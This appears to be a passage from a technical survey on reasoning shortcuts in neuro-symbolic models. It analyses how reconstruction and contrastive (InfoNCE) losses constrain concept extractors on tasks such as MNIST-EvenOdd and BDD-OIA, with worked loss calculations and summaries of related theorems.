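*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) combines a variational autoencoder with a logic program. For an image of two digits, the encoder outputs a symbolic vector of 15 numbers and a style code of eight. A small network turns the symbolic vector into digit probabilities, and ProbLog, the logic language that DeepProbLog builds on, computes the probability of each sum. The model then samples a pair of digits and passes it to the decoder with the style code. The KL penalty does little to keep digit information out of the style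 code, because its weight is only 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for reconstruction, and it also applies to the symbolic vector. The main protection is that the style code has only eight numbers.

One of their experiments works much like a swap test. They drew both codes at random, generated an image and a label, and had a separately trained classifier read the digits in the image. The digits added up to the label 79% of the time. If the decoder had taken the digits from z, their sum would have matched the label about 7% of the time by chance, so the decoder must have relied mainly on the sampled digits.

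However, a test based on sums can't detect every error. Misino and colleagues point out that VAEL may read a 3 followed by a 2 as a 2 followed by a 3, since both add up to 5. They fixed this by labelling the digits in 100 images, one for each pair, so that the model could also handle subtraction and powers. They had described a relabelling shortcut a year before the term "reasoning shortcut" appeared. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues only conjecture that generative models such as VAEL have shortcuts, and they say reconstruction may mitigate them, but it can't prevent this one because it involves no collapse.

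Giving each object its own decoder and style code closes some of the routes by which style can carry information about the object to the decoder. If the whole image shares one style code, information about the first digit can reach the decoder through features computed from anywhere in the picture, whereas with one code per digit it can only come through that digit's own code, which still has to be narrow. In their MNIST experiments for the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues instead used one decoder that rebuilds both digits from 40 numbers. The two digits account for 20 of these, leaving up to 20 for style, compared with eight in VAEL.

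### Style in the concepts

Information can also leak the other way, from style into concepts, if some concept vectors are unused. In MNIST-EvenOdd, no training pair shows two 3s, so an extractor that processes both images together could label an upright 0 and 6 as (0, 6) and a slanted 0 and 6 as (3, 3). Both labels give the correct sum, and the decoder can rebuild both pairs as long as no other training pair gets the label (3, 3).

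The combined loss can even favour this solution, because the concepts now encode the slant and z has less to encode. Making z narrow or penalising it heavily is meant to keep content out of the style code, but it increases this advantage and so encourages solutions that encode style in the concepts.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training sums rule this out for a factorised extractor. If the data are complete, it also cannot happen with any extractor that reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

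Driving rules leave the extractor much more freedom. Once it outputs a red light for a BDD-OIA frame, the car has to stop, and the concept "traffic sign" can be on or off without changing the decision. The extractor could use that concept to encode whether it is night. Darkness affects almost every pixel, so this would help the decoder reconstruct the frame far more than correctly marking a small sign would. The 280 concept vectors for "stop" leave room for about eight bits that the label doesn't determine.

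One might try to remove style from the concepts by training a second network to detect it and training the encoder to prevent detection. *Disentangling Style and Content in Anime Illustrations* (2019) describes how this can fail. A classifier applied to the content code could not recognise the style, but the code still carried it to the decoder. This was possible because multiplying the code by an invertible matrix, and undoing this in the decoder, changes the classifier's input but not the rebuilt image. Applying the classifier to the rebuilt images worked better, since these have to resemble the training images and can't change freely, but some style still got through.

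*Improving Style-Content Disentanglement in Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) limits the capacity of the content code directly, by adding noise of a fixed strength and penalising codes far from zero. Discrete concepts already have limited capacity, but 21 yes-or-no concepts can hold up to 21 bits, and a developer can't lower that limit without removing concepts the rules need.

### Small objects and pixel losses

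The penalty of log 2 for merging two equally common concept vectors assumes an ideal decoder, which could give half its probability to a scene with a red light and half to the same scene with a green one. Most decoders instead output a single image, and the loss adds up the squared or absolute error of each pixel. Their best output for a merged concept is a compromise between the two scenes, so the penalty depends on how many pixels differ between them.

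A traffic light of 20 by 50 pixels covers 1,000 of the 921,600 pixels in a 1280 by 720 frame, or about 0.1%. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a decoder that gets every pixel of the light wrong by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on each of those pixels, or 0.00027 averaged over the frame. Making every pixel in the frame too bright by 0.016 gives the same average error. The decision to stop depends on an even smaller area, the lit lamp.

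Rare objects affect the average reconstruction loss even less. The annotations for BDD-OIA list 163 frames with a person, at most about 1% of the dataset. If the person fills 1% of each of these frames, people make up roughly one pixel in ten thousand across the dataset.

Misino and colleagues found that an autoencoder left out the only object relevant to the label. Each image in their second dataset shows two successive positions of a character on a 3 by 3 grid, and the label is the direction of the move. They compared VAEL with CCVAE, an autoencoder that ties part of its latent code directly to the label and has no logic program. CCVAE predicted every direction correctly, but its generative accuracy was zero because it drew the background without the character. VAEL placed the character consistently with the label 81% of the time, although the standard deviation between runs was 30 percentage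 points.

Misino and colleagues attribute the failure to the model focusing on the background and discarding the small area containing the character. The KL penalty probably contributed too. Their version of CCVAE gives the decoder only the direction and z, so z has to encode the position. Each direction fits six pairs of positions, so specifying the pair takes log 6, or about 1.8, nats. At their KL weight of 10,000, this would add about 18,000 to the loss. CCVAE's reconstruction loss was only about 700 higher than VAEL's, so leaving out the character gave a much lower total loss than encoding its position.

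The same conflict occurs in ordinary photographs. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the pixel variation they explain. They then trained a classifier on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with only some of the components left in. The top components, which explain 90% of the variation, gave a test accuracy of 45%. The bottom components, which account for only 20% of it, gave 55%. (The two sets overlap.)

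An autoencoder learns the top components first because that reduces squared error fastest, but this is the wrong order for recognising objects. Balestriero and LeCun found that it learns the bottom components exponentially more slowly, so it can produce attractive pictures long before its code contains much that helps with recognition. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the reconstruction term may therefore push the concepts towards brightness and background first.

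The mismatch was small for images without a background and grew with more complex backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence of good results on street scenes.

Hiding parts of the input and training the network to rebuild them reduces the problem. Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74% when an autoencoder uses masking. They prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference in their linear model. But the best size and share of the hidden patches vary with the dataset, and most masks made results worse on a set of handwritten Arabic digits. This makes the mask difficult to tune without concept labels, because a model with a shortcut already predicts the task labels correctly.

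### Training with discrete concepts

Computing the reconstruction loss exactly requires running the decoder once for each concept vector that the extractor may output. Two digits require 100 runs, but 21 yes-or-no concepts require about two million. Running the decoder on a single sampled concept vector avoids this, but then no gradient reaches the extractor, because a tiny change in its probabilities usually leaves the sampled concepts unchanged.

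VAEL uses a common workaround called Gumbel-Softmax. It replaces the sampled pair of digits with a list of weights, one for each possible pair:

ω_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / λ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / λ)

Here π_i is the probability of pair i, g_i is random noise, and λ is a temperature. At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one pair, but the gradients become erratic. A higher temperature makes training smoother and gives the decoder a blend of several pairs.

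Blended concepts can also leak information about the image to the decoder, most clearly when the decoder receives the extractor's probabilities directly. Suppose the extractor predicts a 3 with probability 0.99 for every 0 and with probability 0.96 for every 6. For a 0 followed by a 6, the correct sum still has a probability of at least 0.95, so the label loss is at most about 0.05. But the decoder can use the difference between 0.99 and 0.96 to distinguish the 0 from the 6. This lowers the reconstruction loss by up to log 2, or 0.69, even though the most likely label is 3 for both digits. The proof in the counting paper doesn't cover this case because the decoder there receives discrete concepts.

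A decoder may also ignore part of its input. In a variational autoencoder, posterior collapse means the code has the same distribution for every image and therefore carries no information about the image. If the decoder ignores the concepts, the reconstruction loss no longer depends on them and can't rule out any shortcut. If it ignores z, it can't reproduce the handwriting even from the correct concepts, and the loss more strongly favors storing style in spare concept values.

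The penalty on z therefore has to be strong enough to keep the digits out but weak enough to let the handwriting in. *Improving Style-Content Disentanglement in Image-to-Image Translation* fixes the strength of the noise partly to prevent a partial collapse, in which the network disables one component of the code by adding too much noise to it. The method protects the content code of an image-translation model, but it doesn't determine how strong the penalty on z should be.

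Even when all the parts work, training stops slightly above the minimum loss, and a developer can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from collapse. The developer sees only the total loss, which also includes the error in handwriting or background, and nobody knows how low that error can go. Stopping early would matter little if the content term of the loss could be measured separately. For example, if that term were 0.01 and every collapse merged two equally common vectors, each affected image would contribute at least 0.69, so at most 1.4% of images could be affected.

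A low reconstruction loss is weak evidence that a model has learned good concepts. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, one with reconstruction alone and one with an additional classification loss. For a given reconstruction error on the training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Good features evidently don't have to make reconstruction worse, which is encouraging for combining the two losses.

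The reconstruction and label objectives can also conflict during training. In the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues warn that minimising reconstruction can be "non-trivial in practice", especially for complex inputs. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction interfered with the label objectives of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Both models learned the wrong concepts and predicted the sums less well than without reconstruction, so the theorem about joint optima didn't apply to either.

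### Driving scenes

In the 2026 version of their survey, Marconato and colleagues call reconstruction impractical for tasks with complex, real-world inputs such as BDD-OIA. It works when each concept corresponds to a distinct, separable visual feature, as in MNIST. To reconstruct a pedestrian, the model first has to isolate the pedestrian from the background, and they argue that this takes more information than raw pixels provide, such as bounding boxes or segmentation masks, which mark each object's pixels.

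Bounding boxes would help with several of the problems. In a crop around a traffic light, the light fills most of the picture instead of 0.1% of it. The style code no longer has to represent the rest of the street, so it can be much narrower, and each object can have its own decoder.

But human-annotated boxes are seldom available, and automatic detectors add noise, according to the survey. Many detectors also label the objects they find. If a detector already labels a box as a pedestrian, the developer could train on that concept label directly. Boxes also don't suit some of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA. "Road clear" and "no lane on the left" describe something that is absent, so there is no object to crop and reconstruct.

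A decoder could also rebuild features instead of pixels. In their own experiments on BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues gave the concept extractor 2,048 features, computed in advance with the help of an object detector, instead of the images. Rebuilding these features would avoid weighting objects by their area in pixels, but it could preserve only distinctions that the features already contain. The experiments on this dataset tested concept labels and an entropy penalty, but not reconstruction.

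The case against reconstruction in such scenes is based more on argument than on direct tests. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, write that reconstruction fails in harder settings like those in rsbench, a collection of benchmark tasks for reasoning shortcuts. The later survey lists it as untested on BDD-OIA and on Kandinsky and CLEVR, two sets of artificial scenes with several objects. Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead propose comparing inputs with a few labelled examples of each concept. This works without a decoder but gives up the aim of using no concept labels.

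Object-centric models might supply the missing masks. They learn to divide an image into objects without annotations, typically by encoding each object separately and rebuilding the image from all the codes. Misino and colleagues suggest adding such a model to VAEL but leave this to future work. The addition would give each object its own code and decoder, as the per-digit design does for MNIST. But if the model learns to divide the scene by minimising pixel error, a traffic light that covers 0.1% of the frame affects the division as little as it affected the original reconstruction. The model could merge the light into the background, and the concept extractor would then never receive it as a separate object.

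## How contrastive losses separate concepts, and what can be proved

A reconstruction loss detects collapse through the image that a decoder redraws, so it has trouble with anything small or hard to draw. A contrastive loss needs no decoder because it compares predictions in pairs. A positive pair consists of two altered copies of the same input, such as a handwritten 4 rotated slightly and the same 4 shifted slightly. A negative pair consists of altered copies of two different inputs. The loss is low when positive pairs get similar predictions and negative pairs get dissimilar ones.

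### One training step

The best-known contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For single digits, a training step starts with a batch of N images. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each image, and the concept extractor turns the copies of image i into two predictions, u_i and v_i, each a list of ten probabilities. A similarity function then compares every u_i with every v_j. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, write the loss in essentially this form, except that they sum over the batch instead of averaging:

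L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(sim(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(u_i, v_j)/τ) ]

The developer chooses the temperature τ, a positive number. The fraction is the probability of picking the right second copy out of N candidates when more similar candidates are more likely to be picked. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most similar candidates.

In a batch with a 0, a 6 and a 4, the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut with t = 3 labels both 0 and 6 as 3 and labels 4 as 7. The first copy of the 0 has similarity 1 with its second copy, 1 with the copy of the 6, and 0 with the copy of the 4. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, so the fraction is 7.39/15.78, or 0.47, and this image contributes 0.76 to the sum. If the extractor gave 0 and 6 different labels, the fraction would be 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, and the contribution would fall to 0.24.

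Training lowers each negative pair's similarity with a force proportional to that pair's share of the denominator. In this batch the copy of the 6 has a share of 0.47 and the copy of the 4 a share of 0.06, so the loss pushes the 0 away from the 6 about seven times as hard as from the 4. It pushes hardest between inputs that the extractor currently confuses. It never compares a prediction with the digit's correct name.

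As with reconstruction, the full objective adds this loss to the label loss with a positive weight. In the 2026 version of their survey, Marconato and colleagues write that contrastive learning "provides no formal guarantees" for reducing reasoning shortcuts, but that its effect in practice is similar to that of reconstruction. Their overview of remedies lists a guaranteed reduction in the number of shortcuts for reconstruction but not for contrastive learning. It also marks contrastive learning as not evaluated on any of its four groups of tasks, so the comparison with reconstruction is based on an argument about collapse rather than on measurements.

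### An ideal case

Under strong assumptions, a guarantee can be proved with a few lines of elementary algebra, though this proof is not a published theorem about reasoning shortcuts.

Assume the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector for each input. Let the similarity be 1 if two predictions are identical and 0 otherwise, as cosine similarity is for single digits predicted with certainty. Assume the alterations preserve meaning, so that an altered 4 is still a 4. Assume also that the extractor makes the same prediction for all inputs with the same true concept vector, whatever the handwriting, so that a concept map α describes it.

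The two copies of an image then always get the same prediction, and the numerator is e^(1/τ). Call the image under comparison the anchor, and suppose that K of the other N − 1 images share its prediction. The denominator contains K + 1 terms equal to e^(1/τ) and N − 1 − K terms equal to 1, so the anchor's loss is

log(N + (e^(1/τ) − 1)(K + 1)) − 1/τ.

Let P be the chance that a random input shares the anchor's prediction. In a large batch, (K + 1)/N is close to P, and the average loss becomes

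log N − 1/τ + mean of log(1 + (e^(1/τ) − 1)P).

Only the last term depends on α. For an anchor with true concept vector g, P is the combined frequency of the true vectors that α maps to the same prediction as g. This includes g itself, so P is at least the frequency of g, and it is larger whenever another vector in the support has the same prediction. The logarithm increases with P, so the loss is lowest exactly when α is injective on the support. Perfect reconstruction imposes the same condition.

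If the other images are random draws from the data, any batch of two or more images gives the same set of best maps, because a higher P makes a high K more likely and the anchor's loss increases with K. A larger batch only makes the average simpler to write down.

The correct extractor minimises both the label loss and this contrastive loss, so the same number of shortcuts remain as with perfect reconstruction. For the parity of three bits, that number is 575.

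The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of one prediction per true vector. If the alterations leave the slant of the handwriting unchanged, an extractor could ignore the digits, sort the images into ten equal groups by slant, and reach the same contrastive loss as the correct extractor on ten equally frequent digits. The contrastive loss doesn't rule out this extractor, though the labels may.

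### Ten digits at a temperature of 0.5

With ten equally frequent digits and τ = 0.5, the factor e^(1/τ) − 1 is about 6.39. If every digit has its own prediction, P is 0.1 for each and the last term is log 1.639, or 0.494. If two digits share a prediction, P is 0.2 for those two, which raises their term to 0.823 and the average to 0.560.

| Predictions for ten equally frequent digits | Last term of the loss |
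|---|---|
| Every digit correct | 0.494 |
| Full even–odd exchange (t = 1, s = 6) | 0.494 |
| Two digits merged, the rest apart | 0.560 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut with t = 3 and s = 1 | 0.906 |
| All ten digits merged | 2 |

When all ten digits merge, the last term cancels −1/τ and the whole loss equals log N, the same loss as from picking one of the N candidates at random.

The full exchange has the same loss as the correct extractor, because the loss here depends only on which predictions are identical, and a one-to-one renaming doesn't change that. In the actual MNIST-EvenOdd pairs, the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 occur half as often as the others. If the 16 training pairs are equally common, this raises the last term to 0.524 for both the correct extractor and the exchange.

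A collapse raises the contrastive loss more when the temperature τ is lower. Merging two of the ten digits adds 0.137 to the loss of each affected image at τ = 1, 0.329 at τ = 0.5 and 0.693 at τ = 0.1. The last figure is log 2, which is also how much an ideal decoder's loss rises when two equally common vectors share a prediction.

That agreement follows from the limit of the InfoNCE loss. At a low temperature and with a large enough batch, the loss approaches log N minus the entropy of the predicted concepts. This entropy equals the entropy of the true concepts minus the uncertainty about the true concept that remains once the prediction is known. Training can't change the entropy of the true concepts, and the remaining uncertainty is the content term of the reconstruction loss. Under the ideal assumptions, low-temperature InfoNCE and reconstruction therefore penalise every collapse equally.

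At moderate temperatures, the contrastive and reconstruction losses differ most for rare concepts. Suppose a task has 300 equally frequent concept vectors and the extractor merges two of them. At τ = 0.5, the contrastive loss rises by only about 0.02 per affected image, compared with 0.69 for the reconstruction loss. At τ = 0.1, the contrastive increase is also close to 0.69, provided the batch is large enough to contain several examples of each vector. The same maps are best at every temperature, but finding one of them can lower the contrastive loss very little.

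### Comparing pairs or single digits

As with joint and per-digit decoders, the result depends on whether the contrastive loss compares pairs or single digits. If it compares whole predicted pairs and counts two pairs as similar only when both digits agree, α has to be injective only on the 16 training pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd. The loss then allows the same four maps as a joint decoder, including the one with t = 2 and s = 1, which labels both 0 and 8 as 4. At τ = 0.5, the last term is 0.336 for all four maps and 0.461 for the shortcut with t = 3 and s = 1. If the loss compares single digits instead, it allows only the true map and the full exchange.

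Cosine similarity can measure partial agreement between two examples if each example's two predicted digits are joined end to end as one vector of 20 numbers. Two such vectors have similarity 1 if both digits agree, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. A factorised extractor that merges two digits can only add agreements between pairs, so the true map has the lowest loss. In MNIST-EvenOdd, every training pair occurs in both orders, so any two merged digits will be compared in the same position, which raises the loss.

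The last term is 0.444 for the true map and the full exchange, and 0.478 for the map that labels both 0 and 8 as 4. Comparing whole images in this way therefore rules out the collapse that a joint decoder fails to rule out, but only because the extractor processes each digit separately. An extractor that processes both together can make one predicted digit depend on the other, and so remove agreements that the true concepts have.

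### Alignment, uniformity and shared information

The large-batch formula is a special case of a result by Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They study an encoder f that maps each input to a vector of length 1, and prove that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[log E[exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ)]].

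Here x and y form a positive pair and x⁻ is a random input. The gap to this limit shrinks as 1/√M. The first term is lowest if and only if the two members of every positive pair get the same vector, a property Wang and Isola call alignment. The second term favours uniformity, meaning vectors spread evenly over the sphere. If the vectors are hard digit predictions, the first term is −1/τ and the second is the mean of log(1 + (e^(1/τ) − 1)P).

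Their proof assumes that the two members of a positive pair are interchangeable and that each is distributed like the data as a whole. It allows the encoder to be arbitrarily complex. Perfectly uniform encoders minimise the second term if they exist. In a finite dataset, however, an encoder can't be both perfectly uniform and perfectly aligned, because alignment maps all copies of an image to the same vector. Digit predictions are even further from uniform because they have only ten possible vectors. For concepts, the limit is therefore more useful than the ideal of a uniform sphere.

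Many different encoders can minimize both the alignment and uniformity terms. Rotating all the vectors together changes neither term. Minimizing them also leaves open which input features determine a vector's position, as long as the alterations do not change those features.

A common alternative account uses mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) presents log N minus the loss as a lower bound on the mutual information between the representations of the two copies. In the ideal case with ten separate digits, this bound is 2 − 0.494, or 1.51 nats at τ = 0.5. The mutual information itself is log 10, or 2.30 nats, because one copy's prediction fully determines the other's. Merging two digits lowers the bound to 1.44 nats and the true value to 2.16.

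Renaming concepts one-to-one doesn't change mutual information, so this account also can't rule out any such renaming. Wang and Isola warn against relying on the account too heavily, since other researchers had found that tighter bounds on mutual information often lead to worse results on later tasks. If the alterations preserve slant and stroke width, the two copies of an image share these as well as the digit, and we can't tell from high mutual information which of them the prediction contains.

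### Theorems for hidden classes

Concepts are discrete, so the most relevant published theory concerns inputs from unlabelled classes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) assume that both members of a positive pair are drawn independently from the same hidden class. A negative comes from a class picked at random, which may be the anchor's own, an event they call class collision.

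Their theorem bounds the error of a simple classifier built on the learned vectors. Let q be the chance of a collision, and scale the loss so that a representation with no information scores 1. With one negative per anchor, the average loss on two-class tasks is at most

(contrastive loss − q)/(1 − q)

plus an error that shrinks as the unlabelled dataset grows. With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees a classification loss of at most about 0.33.

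The classifier compares an input with the average vector of each class. Computing those averages takes labelled examples, so the theorem does not establish whether an unlabelled concept has the right name. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Arora and colleagues computed each average from five labelled images. Accuracy was 90.6% on two-class tasks and 25.0% when the classifier chose among all 100 classes. They also used the class labels to draw the positive pairs, so these results depend on more supervision than altered copies provide.

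They also describe two cases in which minimizing the contrastive loss leads to complete collapse. In both, the learner has only two encoders to choose from, one that maps every input to the same point and one whose vectors a linear classifier could separate perfectly. The loss is lower for the collapsed encoder because the other encoder's vectors either contain a large component unrelated to the class or vary widely within each class. Hard predictions with one label per true digit avoid both problems, since they have a fixed length and don't vary within a digit.

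Arora and colleagues also argue that too many negatives can hurt, because more of them will come from the anchor's own class. Wang and Isola object that more negatives usually help in experiments. In the ideal case, these same-class collisions do not change which map is best. They account for the entire loss of 0.494, which would be zero if every negative showed a different digit from the anchor, but they add the same amount to the loss of every injective map.

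*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theorem about discrete concepts. They consider vectors with no negative entries and a length of at most 1, which include every probability vector. They assume the encoder can represent any function and has at least as many outputs as there are classes. They prove that the loss is lowest when all members of a class share one vector of length 1 and different classes have vectors at right angles, however common or rare each class is.

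If an extractor has ten outputs for ten digits, and the digits' probability vectors are all at right angles to each other, then each digit gets a probability of 1 on a label of its own. This is because two vectors without negative entries are at right angles only if no position is positive in both, so ten such vectors must divide the ten positions among them, one each. Certainty therefore no longer needs to be a separate assumption. Which digit gets which label is still open. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign them, and only the rules and training labels can reduce that number.

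The theorem holds if both members of a positive pair are independent draws from one class, as Arora and colleagues assume. But Nguyen and colleagues also state it for pairs that are copies of one image, with negatives drawn from the whole dataset, and in that case it can fail. Suppose there are two classes of two images each and an encoder with four outputs. A random negative matches the anchor a quarter of the time if each image has its own vector, and half the time if each class has one vector, so separating the images gives the lower loss. Training without labels uses this kind of pair, which is why the ideal case had to assume one prediction per true concept vector.

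Nguyen and colleagues find that without the ban on negative entries, and with equally common classes, the best class vectors all form the same angle with one another, about 96 degrees for ten classes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same for a loss that uses labels to exclude negatives from the anchor's own class. Every pair of digits is then equally far apart, so nobody could tell from the geometry that 3 lies between 2 and 4, or which vector belongs to which digit.

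Allowing vectors to have negative entries can cause collapse when one class is very common. For InfoNCE without an adjustable temperature, Nguyen and colleagues prove that once one class makes up at least 92.92% of the data and the others are equally rare, all the rare classes share a single vector at the optimum. Their result for non-negative vectors has no such threshold. A developer can therefore avoid this collapse by applying the loss to the concept probabilities instead of a hidden layer with positive and negative values.

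Two other papers relax the theory's assumptions. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) covers encoders that only come close to the minimum. Their class vectors are approximately constant and approximately equally spaced, as long as several error terms are small, including one for positive pairs whose members belong to different classes. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) allows hidden classes to overlap slightly and proves that an encoder with no negative outputs recovers the features describing each input's classes, up to rescaling and reordering, where reordering is again a change of names.

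### Theorems for continuous factors

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that, under strict conditions, contrastive learning can recover the factors that generated the data, such as an object's position or colour. These factors must be spread uniformly over a sphere. The factors of a positive example must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around those of the anchor. This is a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere in which every point remains possible. Different factors must also produce different inputs, the encoder must be flexible enough, and the number of negative examples must grow without limit.

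The proof first shows that minimising the loss makes the encoder's distribution over positive examples match the true one. Since both distributions depend only on the angles between points, the encoder must preserve those angles. The only maps of a sphere that do so are rotations and reflections, so the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale.

When the factors lie in a box or another convex region, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the dot product with a distance and recover the factors up to an invertible linear map plus a shift. For a special family of distributions, they recover them up to reordering and sign flips. That would be close to what a concept extractor needs, but the conditions don't fit discrete concepts, because the theory allows a positive example to have any value of every factor, whereas the alterations for a digit must not change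 which digit it is.

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study alterations that change some factors, v, and keep the others, u, fixed. In the limit of many negatives, an encoder that shrinks v slightly relative to u achieves a lower loss than any rotation or reflection. Both members of a positive pair have the same u, so giving u more weight brings them closer together, and a small enough change barely reduces uniformity.

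Their experiments used factors on an ordinary sphere and five generators that turned those factors into inputs. When all the factors could change, a standard network recovered them almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.99, where 1 means that a linear formula predicts the true factors exactly. With one factor fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the generators and to 0.72 for the fifth. Networks designed to reverse a particular generator still reached at least 0.88, so their architecture made recovery possible where the loss alone was not enough.

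For concept learning, shrinking the changing part is what a developer wants, because a concept extractor is supposed to ignore handwriting. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also propose a corrected loss that draws its negatives only from inputs with the same fixed part as the anchor. Rotations and reflections are among the minimisers of this loss but aren't the only ones, and R² reached only 0.60 to 0.65. The corrected loss would be a poor choice for digits, because the negatives for a 4 would all be other 4s and the loss would never compare a 4 with a 9.

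*InfoNCE* (2024), a paper on the gap between this theory and practice, makes a less drastic change by adapting the loss to alterations that change some factors more than others. It proves that the factors are still recoverable, but reports that recovering more style goes with lower classification accuracy. It also notes that even the relaxed assumptions may be too strong for real data.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim for the separation that concept learning needs. They divide the factors into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. The mapping from factors to images must be smooth and invertible, all combinations of factor values must be possible, and every style factor must have some chance of changing. The encoder must have as many outputs as there are content factors. Under these conditions, if a smooth encoder aligns positive pairs perfectly and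 maximises the entropy of its outputs, those outputs are an invertible function of the content alone.

The proof first shows that the output cannot depend on a style factor, because changing that factor would sometimes give the two copies different outputs and break alignment. It then shows that the output must keep all of the content, because otherwise its entropy could be higher. The proof applies to InfoNCE only in the limit of many negatives, where the loss behaves approximately like alignment plus an entropy term.

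In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content from the learned code with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, R² was 0.07 when content and style were independent and every style factor changed, but 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder stored style separately, since much of style can be predicted from content alone in that setting.

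They prove all this only for continuous factors, although they expect it to hold more broadly. The ideal case for digits has the same outcome in discrete form, because an invertible function on a finite set of concept vectors is a one-to-one renaming. But the continuous proof doesn't apply to digits, because it requires smooth functions and outputs that can fill a region evenly, and neither is possible with ten discrete labels.

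"Content" in this theorem includes everything the alterations preserve, whether or not the rules use it. If a developer rotates and shifts the digits but never changes their stroke width, stroke width counts as content. The theorem then guarantees that an encoder with enough outputs keeps stroke width. A concept extractor with spare values could use them to store it.

Finally, a model can recover the content as a whole without recovering each concept. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes results of this kind as identifying shared content as a block, but not the individual factors in it. This also applies to discrete concepts. In three-bit parity, every map that remains under an ideal contrastive loss preserves the three bits as a block, but most mix several true bits in at least one predicted bit.

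## Where contrastive losses fail

In the ideal case, a contrastive loss rules out the same shortcuts as perfect reconstruction. This requires that the extractor makes one prediction per true concept vector, the similarity is either 1 or 0, the alterations preserve meaning, and the loss compares the predicted concepts themselves. If any of these conditions fails, the combined loss can be lower for a shortcut than for the correct extractor.

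### False negatives and split concepts

With ten equally common digits, a batch of 256 images contains about 25 other images of the anchor's digit. InfoNCE treats them as negatives, so the literature calls them false negatives. They do no harm in the ideal case, where all 3s get the same prediction regardless of handwriting. But a real network can distinguish 3s by slant or stroke width. If it has unused concept values, it can lower the loss by splitting the 3s into groups with different labels.

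In MNIST-EvenOdd, an extractor that processes both images together has such spare values, because the correct extractor uses only 16 of the 23 digit pairs that have one of the training sums. If two predictions count as similar only when both digits agree, the last term of the correct extractor's large-batch loss is 0.336 at τ = 0.5. An extractor that spreads the images with each sum evenly over all the digit pairs with that sum gets a lower value, 0.255, and still predicts every label correctly.

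These groups don't have to match the digits. If the alterations preserve slant, the extractor could sort all images with the sum 6 into seven groups by slant, one for each pair of digits with that sum, regardless of which digits they show. This would both split and collapse concepts, and the combined loss would still be lower than for the correct extractor.

Well-chosen alterations increase the loss from splitting a concept into groups. If two altered copies of an image land in different groups, their similarity is 0 instead of 1, which adds 1/τ, or 2, to the loss for that pair. Splitting lowers the loss by only 0.081 in the example, so the advantage disappears once about 4% of positive pairs land in different groups. The alterations therefore need to link all the images of a concept. One small rotation won't turn an upright 3 into a strongly slanted one, but a chain of small rotations connects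 them through the 3s in between. Any border between two groups cuts that chain, though the penalty is small if few images lie near the border.

*InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (2023) proves that if an encoder outputs binary features and one of them splits a cluster of linked images, changing that feature to take the same value across the whole cluster lowers the loss. The proof assumes that the network can represent the change and that the encoder already uses its possible outputs almost evenly, although some may stay practically unused.

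### Correcting for false negatives

The share of false negatives depends on how common a concept is, and larger batches don't reduce it. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) measured this share for chest X-rays paired with sentences from medical reports. For the sentence "No lung opacity", about 67% of the supposed negatives were X-rays it correctly described, in batches of both 128 and 1,024. For "fracture", the share was below 2%. The paper's remedy gives partial credit to reports that agree with an image on some findings, but this requires knowing the findings, which amounts to having concept labels.

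*Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) presents a correction that needs only the frequency of each class and some extra positive examples. With ten equally common digits, a tenth of all random images show the anchor's digit. The method uses the extra positives to estimate how much these images add to the denominator, then subtracts that amount. Without labels, however, the only extra positives are more copies of the anchor. If a digit is split into two groups and those copies always stay in the anchor's group, the correction makes splitting lower the loss by more. With twenty labels for ten digits, splitting every digit in two lowers the large-batch loss by 0.22 without the correction and by 0.44 with it, again at τ = 0.5.

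*I-Con* (2025) notes that false negatives matter most when there are few classes. It changes the target instead of the denominator, moving some probability from the second copy of an image to the other images in the batch. If those images all get equal shares, this also weakens the penalty for collapse, because the new target gives the same probability to other 3s and 5s.

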